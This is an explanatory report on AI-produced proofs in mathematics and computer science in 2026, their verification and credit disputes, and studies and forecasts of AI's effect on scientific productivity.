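But no human can yet follow the proof. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and gave up after more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop." In Heidari and Mohseni's terms, mathematicians have verified the result but do not understand it. Verification is enough for the many papers that prove theorems assuming the hypothesis, because those theorems now hold unconditionally. But mathematicians also hoped that a proof would explain why the primes behave this way, and so far they have no explanation.

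### True answers that don't make software faster

The new exponents for 3SUM and shortest paths settle two theoretical questions, but they will not speed up anyone's software. The saving for 3SUM is a factor of

n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008

For a list of a billion numbers, this is 1.017, so the new method takes 1.6% fewer steps. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the atoms in the observable universe, for the method to halve the number of steps. These figures overstate the gain because they leave out constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous." They expect better exponents, and left some slightly better ones out of the paper to keep it simple.

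The result on 3-SAT is similar. A 3-SAT puzzle has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of rules that mention three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Since 1999 many theorists had assumed that the time must be at least 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed *c* above 0, which they called the exponential-time hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow reports that OpenAI's algorithm replaces *c* with a quantity that shrinks as *n* grows, roughly

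log log n / √(log n)

It shrinks very slowly. Using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors, it is still 0.97 for a million variables. Two computer scientists soon wrote simpler versions of the proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on a site that labels papers by how well people understand them, with the label "some parts."

Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule that serves every customer. The limits define a many-sided shape called a polytope, and the best plan is at one of its corners. The simplex method, a standard technique, moves from corner to corner along the edges. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether a polytope with *n* faces in *d* dimensions always has a path of at most *n* − *d* edges between any two corners. A cube does, since it has 6 faces in 3 dimensions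 and opposite corners are 3 edges apart.

In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5% more edges to get from one corner to another than the Hirsch conjecture allows. Mathematicians then concentrated on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a weaker claim that the number of edges needed never exceeds some fixed polynomial in *n*, the number of faces, and *d*, the dimension. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running a public collaboration in 2010 that did not settle the problem. OpenAI's model has now disproved the conjecture. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI did not disclose how much computing time this took or how far its researchers steered the model, so the human contribution cannot be assessed.

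In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted the disproof without reading it because it came with a Lean check. Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, expects it to have little practical effect. The smallest shape in the proof has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, according to a figure Huiberts got from a language model. Simplex software also uses tricks that the conjecture ignores, such as slightly shifting the limits, and Huiberts had already helped prove that a version with this trick is always reasonably fast.

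OpenAI's other result in this field is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic steps it takes depends on how many numbers describe the problem, but not on how many digits they have. Earlier methods with guaranteed efficiency could need more steps if the numbers were longer. The new algorithm may or may not lead to better software. The first method with guaranteed efficiency, from 1979, was also a landmark, but it was too slow to replace the simplex method.

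### How reliable are the other proofs?

These results are the most prominent of several hundred. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and Buzzard found that about 45% came with some Lean code. In about 38 of 290 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise. According to Buzzard, nobody had done the remaining checks, though he had no reason to think they would fail.

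OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists part of the release. By mid-November, a sign error had led OpenAI to retract three papers that had no Lean code. That is less than 1% of such papers, but few people had read them closely. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) used an AI reviewer on 11 of OpenAI's papers on central problems, and the reviewer reported nontrivial mistakes in all 11. An AI reviewer can be wrong, and many mistakes in proofs can be repaired, so the true error rate could be almost anywhere between these figures.

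A contest called First Proof gives a better idea of how often AI fails than a list of solved problems does, because it fixes the problems in advance. In its second round, four teams' systems had 24 hours to solve ten research problems without human help, and two or three referees judged each answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reproduces the verdicts. On a problem about lattices, for instance, the referees accepted the proofs from OpenAI and the University of California, Los Angeles, and rejected Princeton's, while ETH Zurich's team submitted nothing.

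### The dispute over credit for Yang–Mills

Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used the quantum version for decades, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof of this and of the "mass gap," which means that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's result covers the first part, but the mass gap was still an open problem in late November.

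OpenAI gave its proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Douglas, Gross and colleagues explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills, so the committee wrote stricter tests, which the proof passed.

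The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Its statement does not name that work, so readers can't tell how much of the argument was new. Lean checks whether each step is correct, regardless of who thought of it first. Some researchers criticized the committee for withholding the proof while it checked correctness and credit. On November 25 the committee released everything it had and promised that, until physicists agreed on a policy, it would not delay future material.

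OpenAI had faced a similar argument in September, when it announced a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its agents took 88 hours, according to Awan's *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026). Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described the progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem, as well as his dealings with OpenAI. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that their work followed a program begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

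Some mathematicians now document which ideas are their own. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) lists the seven lemmas and propositions proved using OpenAI's models. It also gives the dates of three talks in March and April 2026 that presented its main ideas, to show that those ideas came before the latest AI breakthroughs.

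## Effects of AI on research output as a whole

AI's results in mathematics don't show whether it makes scientists in general more productive. For about six months, one study seemed to answer that question. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an American company with more than 1,000 researchers that had introduced an AI tool for finding new materials. The paper reported that teams with the tool found 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder.

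The paper appealed to economists because it said the company had introduced the tool to its teams at random. Studies of AI in science usually compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not, and those groups may differ in other ways. Random assignment removes this problem. The paper also seemed to follow the tool's effect from discoveries to products, which researchers can rarely do.

The Wall Street Journal, *Nature* and The Atlantic covered the findings, according to Futurism. The work "floored" professors in the field, according to Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI*. Toner-Rodgers submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

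On May 16, 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in Toner-Rodgers's preprint. Two MIT economists thanked in the preprint, David Autor and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, had reported their concerns to the university, which began a confidential review in February. MIT told Toner-Rodgers to withdraw the preprint. When he did not, it asked the site hosting the preprint to mark it as withdrawn. He is no longer at the university.

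MIT, citing student privacy, never explained publicly what was wrong with the data. Its statement is a good reason to ignore the 44% figure, but not evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists. Acemoglu and Autor said they went public because the paper was already affecting projections of what AI would do for science, although no journal had published it.

### What scientists report about their own work

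The largest recent studies of how scientists use AI come from companies that sell it. They combine records of what people asked the AI for with surveys in which people report how much they gained.

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, analyzed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed more than 600 scientists. Nearly half of the scientists said they used AI every day. On average, they reported saving almost 7 hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

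*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, covers 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a program that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. Software sorted more than half a million of their messages by purpose. Reading made up 27.7% of the average scientist's scientific messages, writing 26.9%, and requests for AI to carry out a whole piece of research 0.4% (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). In a survey of 251 participants, scientists estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI.

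The two surveys could agree, despite their very different figures, if the 1.9 applied only to tasks done with AI and scientists spent about 8 hours a week on those. Without AI, those tasks would take 8 × 1.9 = 15.2 hours, so AI would save 7.2 hours, close to the 7 reported. Over a whole week, the speedup is much smaller than 1.9. Someone who works 50 hours and saves 7 would otherwise need 57, so AI makes the work 57/50, or 1.14, times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the overall gain would be small because AI speeds up only a small part of the week.

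The gains also differ by task. Participants in OpenAI's survey estimated that, without AI, writing research software would take 2.83 times as long and administration 1.35 times as long, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). The overall figure of 1.9 averages eight kinds of work, so it may not apply to a scientist who spends most of the week at a laboratory bench.

These estimates may be too high. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts them because people are bad at judging their own productivity, and he thinks AI enthusiasts are especially bad at it. His comment appears in 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s report on the study. OpenAI's participants had applied for free access to its models and then volunteered for a survey about AI, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than other scientists. To protect their privacy, nobody at OpenAI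 read the messages, so nobody could check by hand whether the software had sorted them correctly.

In the survey's most quoted result, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimated how long it would take with AI. In mathematics and statistics, 31% expected it within three years, compared with 10% in engineering. These are forecasts by people who like the product, and they don't measure past discoveries.

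### Checking and the backlog of ideas

Scientists have to check what AI gives them, which uses up some of the time it saves. About 45% of OpenAI's respondents named checking and correcting output as a difficulty, more than named any other problem. In the usage records, scientists followed up on about a third of requests by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its answer, and they did this more often for requests that needed more expertise. Respondents to the Google survey also said they spent substantial time checking output. If scientists don't subtract that time when they estimate their savings, their estimates are too high.

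The Google survey also found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month and used to come up with 10. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory still tests 10, and the list of untested ones grows by 10 every month. The extra ideas are useful only if the scientists can pick the best 10 of the 20. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks are moving to physical experiments and validation.

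Scientists use AI for ideas. In OpenAI's study, 68% of participants sent at least three messages to find or refine research ideas. They asked ChatGPT to propose a research question in about 23% of such messages, and in most of the others they brought their own question or idea. Chris Liao, one of the study's researchers, says it is still unclear how many of the AI's ideas end up in papers.

A third company study, Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), drew on about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Scientists used Claude most for tasks that AI already does well, not for the ones they considered hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). This limits the effect on science if the hardest tasks are also the ones that hold up a project.

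All three companies benefit if people believe that AI speeds up science, but two of them published unfavorable findings about their products, such as the backlog and the time spent checking. Those findings are more credible than the headline savings because the companies had no commercial reason to exaggerate them.

### Papers, citations and topics

Published papers provide evidence that doesn't depend on scientists' self-reports. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* accepted, analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, and found that 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, used AI as a method.

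Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for the others. Teams that used AI were also smaller, with about two junior members instead of three. AI may be doing some of the work that used to go to students, which would leave fewer places for them to learn it.

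Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with another model, which places each paper in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered a median of 4.63% less than batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. AI papers were concentrated in topics with plenty of data, and they found little connection between this concentration and funding priorities or how influential a topic already was.

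The paper's claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" is stronger than its measurement supports. The 4.63% is the difference between AI papers and other papers, not between science with AI and science without it. Since AI papers are less than 1% of the total, they could be narrow as a group without making science as a whole any narrower. A shared method may also make papers appear more similar in the model. Papers that all use electron microscopes would probably also cover a narrower range of topics than a random sample, but that wouldn't show that microscopes had narrowed science. Comparing AI with other common methods would show how much of the gap is particular to AI.

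Most of the data also come from before ChatGPT, when using AI usually meant training a model on a large dataset. Early signs don't suggest that language models are spreading research across more topics, though they might, since they can work on subjects with little data. Hao and colleagues got similar preliminary results for the most recent period, and scientists in the Google survey reported a shift toward safer questions. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, told *Nature* that using AI to come up with ideas could concentrate research on the same popular topics.

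### Evidence that AI papers are more novel

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) reached a more favorable result in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* They compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that did not, all published between 2004 and 2024, and measured novelty in two ways.

Under one measure, a paper counts as highly novel if it is in the top 10% of its field for citing journals and conferences that other papers rarely cite together. AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to reach that level than similar papers without AI. Under the other measure, a paper counts as novel if its title or abstract contains a new phrase that at least one later paper also uses. AI papers were only 5.0 points more likely to do this.

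Ding and colleagues also separated papers that applied an existing AI model from papers that adapted a model to a problem in their field. Applying an existing model was associated with a 19.1-point advantage in unusual references but only a 2.3-point advantage in new phrases. Adapting a model was associated with advantages of 12.0 and 10.2 points, respectively. They conclude that AI used as a ready-made tool mainly helps scientists recombine existing knowledge and seldom leads them to new concepts.

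The references measure probably favors AI papers because a biologist who uses a neural network will usually cite computer science conferences as well as biology journals, an unusual combination in biology. The paper then scores as novel even if its question is ordinary. The measure based on new phrases avoids most of this problem, and its smaller result is more convincing. However, in the raw data AI papers were slightly less likely than others to introduce a new phrase, and the advantage appeared only after Ding and colleagues adjusted for the field, the year, the number of authors and other differences.

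The two studies can both be right, because one measures how unusual each paper is and the other measures how much the papers in a group differ from one another. If 100 geologists apply the same neural network to the same satellite images, each paper may differ from most geology papers while the 100 papers closely resemble one another.

### The selection problem

Neither study can show that AI caused the differences it found, because scientists decide for themselves whether to use AI. Suppose that AI has no effect on output, that prolific scientists publish 6 papers a year and that everyone else publishes 1. If 70% of AI users are prolific, but only 10% of other scientists are, the averages are

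0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5

for AI users and

0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5

for the others. AI users would publish three times as much, almost exactly the ratio that Hao and colleagues report, although AI had done nothing.

Hao and colleagues anticipated this objection. They compared scientists who had been in similar positions early in their careers, found that AI users still did better, and concluded that AI itself contributes to the advantage. The comparison strengthens their case but doesn't rule out other causes, since careers diverge later for many reasons, such as large grants.

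Another difficulty is that the study identifies AI users by whether they have published a paper that uses AI, so scientists who publish more have more chances to be counted. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, 26% of scientists with 30 papers would have at least one AI paper, compared with 3% of scientists with 3 papers. AI users would then look more productive even though AI use was random.

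Ding and colleagues compare papers instead of people and present their results as associations. They adjust for the number of authors, institutions and countries, but not for funding or ability. A strong, well-funded team may be more likely both to use AI and to choose an unusual question.

Selection may also explain the narrower range of topics. If scientists turn to AI in areas that have plentiful data and were already crowded, AI did not cause the crowding. Comparing similar fields before and after some of them adopt a tool would be more informative. Hill and Stein made a comparison like this for AlphaFold and found that basic research moved toward proteins that biologists had neglected.

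Random assignment would largely solve the problem, which is why Toner-Rodgers's paper attracted so much attention. OpenAI is well placed to run such a study. Its program for academics was due to award another 50,000 free subscriptions from November 23, 2026, on a first-come, first-served basis. If the company instead chose randomly among eligible applicants and followed both groups for a few years, it could measure the effect on papers, topics and careers. Applicants who weren't chosen could buy a subscription or use a competitor's model, so the comparison would understate the effect of AI. It would still be much better evidence than a survey of volunteers.

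### Whether more papers mean more progress

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that science may not advance any faster even if AI makes scientists publish more. They point out that the number of papers has grown enormously over the past century, but by most measures progress has been steady or has slowed. They infer that something other than the production of papers limits progress, and compare AI to extra lanes on a highway where the delay is at a tollbooth. One possible limit is scientists' attention. As a field grows, its scientists can read a smaller share of what it publishes, so they rely more on work that is already famous, and new ideas have trouble getting noticed. More papers would make this worse.

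Critics worry that AI could hold back scientific understanding, because researchers may feel little need to replace a poor theory when they have a model that predicts well. They also worry about errors, since researchers who can produce a machine-learning study in a day may not spend a week checking it.

The best reply is that the extra research may have kept progress from falling, since many economists believe ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose the average unit of research comes to produce half as much progress because the easy discoveries are gone. The amount of research then has to double just to keep progress level. Papers would multiply while progress stayed flat, which is the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but without the extra research, progress would have halved. On this view, science needs a technology that greatly increases the amount of research.

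Both explanations fit the historical record, and they differ mainly on whether anyone can check and absorb the additional work. The reply is strong when results are easy to check. AI settled several long-standing questions in mathematics and computer science in 2026, and those results are progress. But Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case when checking takes experiments or expert attention, and the backlog of untested hypotheses is what we would expect if they are right.

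Theoretical computer science has seen both progress and a sharp rise in submissions. In November 2026, the public list of submissions to the 2027 edition of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, showed 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions. This was despite a new limit of five papers per author. With the same number of referees, each paper would get less than half as much of their time. Some of the additional papers probably build on that autumn's breakthroughs, such as the faster methods for 3SUM. But the program committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's new rules allow authors to use AI but require a video in which one of them explains the work.

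Referees may also use AI, which could relieve some of the pressure. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study already used ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid it.

As papers get easier to write, the number a scientist publishes becomes a worse measure of ability. Lance Fortnow reported in November 2026 that a group of theory faculty had urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, with no limit on earlier ones, and to test how well candidates understand them. If other fields did the same, publishing three times as many papers would no longer help a scientist's career much.

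## How dated forecasts about AI and science have scored

On November 24, 2025, the US government launched the Genesis Mission, a program to give researchers AI tools, computing power and federal data. The Department of Energy (2025), which runs it, said it would "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade." Scoring this promise, one of the largest about AI and science, requires a way to measure scientific progress, and counting papers is a poor one. Heads of AI companies have also attached dates to promises about disease and discovery, and a few of those dates have passed. Panels of experts have made forecasts on similar subjects, which are easier to score because they include probabilities.

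### The Genesis Mission

The stated aim of the president's order, White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), is to "dramatically accelerate scientific discovery." The order includes no measure of productivity and does not contain the word "double." In June 2026 the program's director, Darío Gil, applied the goal of doubling R&D productivity to "America's trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine," as quoted in Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). That total includes research by companies, which the government does not control.

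To double in ten years, productivity has to grow by about 7.2% a year. How hard that is depends on the measure. Submissions to the computer science conference STOC roughly doubled in one year, so by a count of papers one field has already reached the goal. But new drugs per billion dollars of research fell for 60 years and have not recovered. If officials choose the measure in 2035, they can probably find one that doubled. The think tank IFP recommends in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that the department offer quantifiable outcomes and that Congress require clarity about the program's concrete goals.

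The order also set some short deadlines, which are easier to check. The energy secretary had 60 days, until January 23, 2026, to submit a list of at least 20 research challenges to the president's science adviser. The department had published 26 by February 13, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). By August 21 the secretary had to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of a shared research platform, which was a weak test because almost any attempt would meet it. The department has since launched a platform, the American Science Cloud, and given 342 organizations access, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*.

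These are steps toward faster research, but they don't show that it has become faster. If the program falls short, a lack of money may also become an excuse. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies $2.5 billion, but both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Gil told Wilkinson that the program was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having." Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil also disputes reports that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis. If the office is doing so, any loss in the other research should count against the doubling.

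### Promises by heads of AI companies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would compress "the progress that human biologists would have achieved" over 50 to 100 years "into 5-10 years," as quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*. The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes his condition that the period starts "after powerful AI is developed." Amodei has since written, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away or considerably further off. If it arrived in 2027, the forecast would come due between 2032 and 2037. Scoring it would require an estimate of how much biologists would have achieved by 2100 without powerful AI, and there is no accepted way to make one.

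In April 2025 Demis Hassabis told CBS News that AI might one day help cure all disease. Asked about the end of disease, he said, "I think that's within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so." A drug usually takes about nine years to go from a finished molecule to the market, so to end disease by the spring of 2035, chemists would have needed to design every missing drug by the spring of 2026. The time Koller's team thinks AI could save would extend that deadline only into 2027. Meeting Hassabis's date would therefore require much faster trials, or treatments that don't need trials.

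The date may also be moving, and a forecast that always stays a decade away can never be scored. In June 2026 an interviewer still described Hassabis as believing that AI would help cure every disease "within a decade" (Nickson 2026, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*). Those are the interviewer's words, though, and the "or so" in the original forecast leaves room for an extra year.

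In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. The first forecast came true, since AI found new proofs of major theorems in 2026. On a loose reading, though, both forecasts were already true when he made them. AlphaEvolve had improved on the best known answers to some open problems a month earlier, and robots were mixing powders in the A-Lab in 2023.

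### The Brier score

A forecaster who states probabilities can get a numerical score. The usual one is named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Let *p* be the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and let *o* be 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Over *N* forecasts,

Brier score = Σ (p − o)² / N

A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

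Take an invented case in which companies make ten promises and keep three. An enthusiast gives each promise an 80% chance. The error is 0.2 for each promise they keep and 0.8 for each one they break, so the score is

(3 × 0.04 + 7 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.46

A skeptic who gives each promise a 30% chance scores

(3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21

The skeptic knows how often companies keep their promises but not which ones they will keep. A third forecaster gives a 60% probability to each of the three promises that companies keep and 10% to each of the rest, and scores 0.055. Calibration alone is therefore less useful than calibration combined with some ability to tell which promises companies will keep.

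Amodei, Hassabis and Altman gave no probabilities, so their forecasts have no Brier scores. Scoring them would require converting words to numbers, such as "likely" to 70% and "maybe" to 40%, and the result would depend on who chose the numbers.

### What experts and forecasters expected

The longest-running surveys come from the research group AI Impacts. In 2016 it and its collaborators asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. Their median estimate for routinely proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, including choosing which theorems to prove, was about 43 years, or around 2059. AI had proved a number of such theorems by 2026. The milestone may not have been strictly met, because people still chose many of the questions, but 2059 now looks much too late.

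AI Impacts' surveys also show that such estimates are unstable. In 2023, 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

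The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, including subject experts and "superforecasters," people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores on that question, which are the squared errors of their forecasts, are 0.95 and 0.84 respectively. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three written tests.

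Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, such as the use of nuclear weapons, but it would have done badly on AI.

The institute's newer project is a panel of 339 experts, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the panel gave more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the median for 2030 was 20.4% among the experts and 20.5% among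 the superforecasters. A stricter question on the forecasting site Metaculus required AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Only 17 people had answered it, and their median date was December 2035.

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on September 8, 2026. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that the company had started work only a week earlier, prompted by a false rumor that others had solved two Millennium problems. The proof covers the versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said that the problem "has apparently been settled" (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The experts had therefore greatly underestimated AI, at least in mathematics.

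The experts' official score may still turn out well. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed in the institute's article, read "solved" to mean that the Clay institute has accepted the solution. Clay's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. That makes a "yes" by 2027 practically impossible, and Mayland gave it 2%, against 40% for 2030. If Clay accepts a solution by 2030, he scores 0.36 on that question and the median expert 0.63. But Clay took seven years to act after the publication of the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture. A similar delay would run past 2030, giving Mayland 0.16 and the median expert an excellent 0.04, even though AI did in 2026 what the experts had doubted.

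Forecasts about drugs are harder to score because they depend more on definitions. Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising* reports that Diogo Rau, an Eli Lilly executive, predicted in late 2025 that an AI-discovered drug could reach the market by 2030. One prediction market, reproduced in Mantic's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, counts a drug only if AI helped design the molecule. Baricitinib does not qualify, and zasocitinib's eligibility is open to dispute. Rentosertib should qualify, but its Phase III results are due late in 2029. A review of average length would put the decision in early 2031, after the market closes, though a faster review could produce one in time.

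The expert panel also disagreed widely about drugs. They estimated what share of 2040 sales of recently approved drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI methods available after 2022. A quarter of them expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%.

### Promises and results

Scoring in the table is strict, so a promise hedged with "maybe" still counts as a prediction. The table leaves out forecasts of automated AI researchers because judging them requires different evidence.

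| Promise | Made | Due | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning does better than radiologists (Hinton) | 2016 | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | AI improves screening, but radiologists still make the decisions | Missed |
| Treatments for 100 genetic diseases (Recursion) | 2010s | 2025 | No approved drug | Missed |
| AI creates all new drugs (Hopkins, Exscientia) | January 2020 | End of the decade | None fully approved by late 2026 | Not due |
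| 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 (Amodei) | October 2024 | 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" | No agreed start or measure | Cannot be scored |
| Isomorphic's first drug in trials (Hassabis) | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Hassabis moved the target to the end of 2026 | Missed |
| DeepMind solves a Millennium problem (Hassabis) | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 | Missed |
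| The end of disease (Hassabis) | April 2025 | About 2035 | Still far off | Not due |
| AI has "novel insights" (Altman) | June 2025 | 2026 | New proofs of major theorems | Met |
| Robots do real-world tasks (Altman) | June 2025 | 2027 | Some already did | Cannot be scored |
| Anyone can command the intellectual capacity of everyone in 2025 (Altman) | 2025 | 2035 | No test proposed | Cannot be scored |
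| A list of 20 research challenges (Genesis Mission) | November 2025 | January 2026 | 26 published by mid-February | Met, perhaps late |
| Research productivity doubles (Genesis Mission) | November 2025 | 2035 | No agreed measure | Not due |
| An AI-discovered drug on the market (Rau, Eli Lilly) | Late 2025 | 2030 | Decision on zasocitinib due in March 2027 | Not due |

Six of the 13 promises have a result, and two of those came true. One of the two was for a list that a government department could write on its own.

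One of the missed promises came close. Mayland recalls Hassabis saying in early 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Another company solved one about two months after that period ended.

### Does fast checking explain the errors?

Koller argues that AI improves quickly where feedback is fast and cheap. If so, we would expect forecasts to err by being too cautious about proofs and tests that a computer can grade, and too optimistic about anything that needs clinical trials, factories or institutions.

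The 2022 tournament offers the best evidence for this because it included questions about both AI and climate technology. Participants were too cautious about AI in mathematics and too optimistic about new climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. These technologies need factories but don't depend much on AI, so the comparison is better evidence about slow industries in general than about AI in science.

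FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in late 2024, the best AI score was 2%. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a contributor recalls a feeling that AI would not pass 5% for years. The best score reached 10 to 25% within months. By contrast, Recursion and Isomorphic both missed their forecast dates. Drug companies have, however, sped up the steps that give quick feedback. According to ProMarket, Absci can design a working antibody by testing fewer than a hundred candidates, where older methods screened millions of compounds.

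Several cases don't fit:

- Epoch AI asked forecasters how well AI would do on five computer-graded tests in 2025. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was about right for two, including FrontierMath, and fairly close for two more. Only on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was it far too low, by 20 percentage points.
- AI did not pass 85% on FrontierMath before 2026, a question that 293 people forecast on Metaculus. Anyone who had expected fast feedback to guarantee a high score by then was wrong.
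- Hassabis was too optimistic about a Millennium problem, though mathematics has the fastest checks of all.
- Hinton was too optimistic about reading medical images, although a hospital can compare a model with its radiologists in weeks.
- The Department of Energy, a large institution, produced more research challenges than the order required, and roughly on time.

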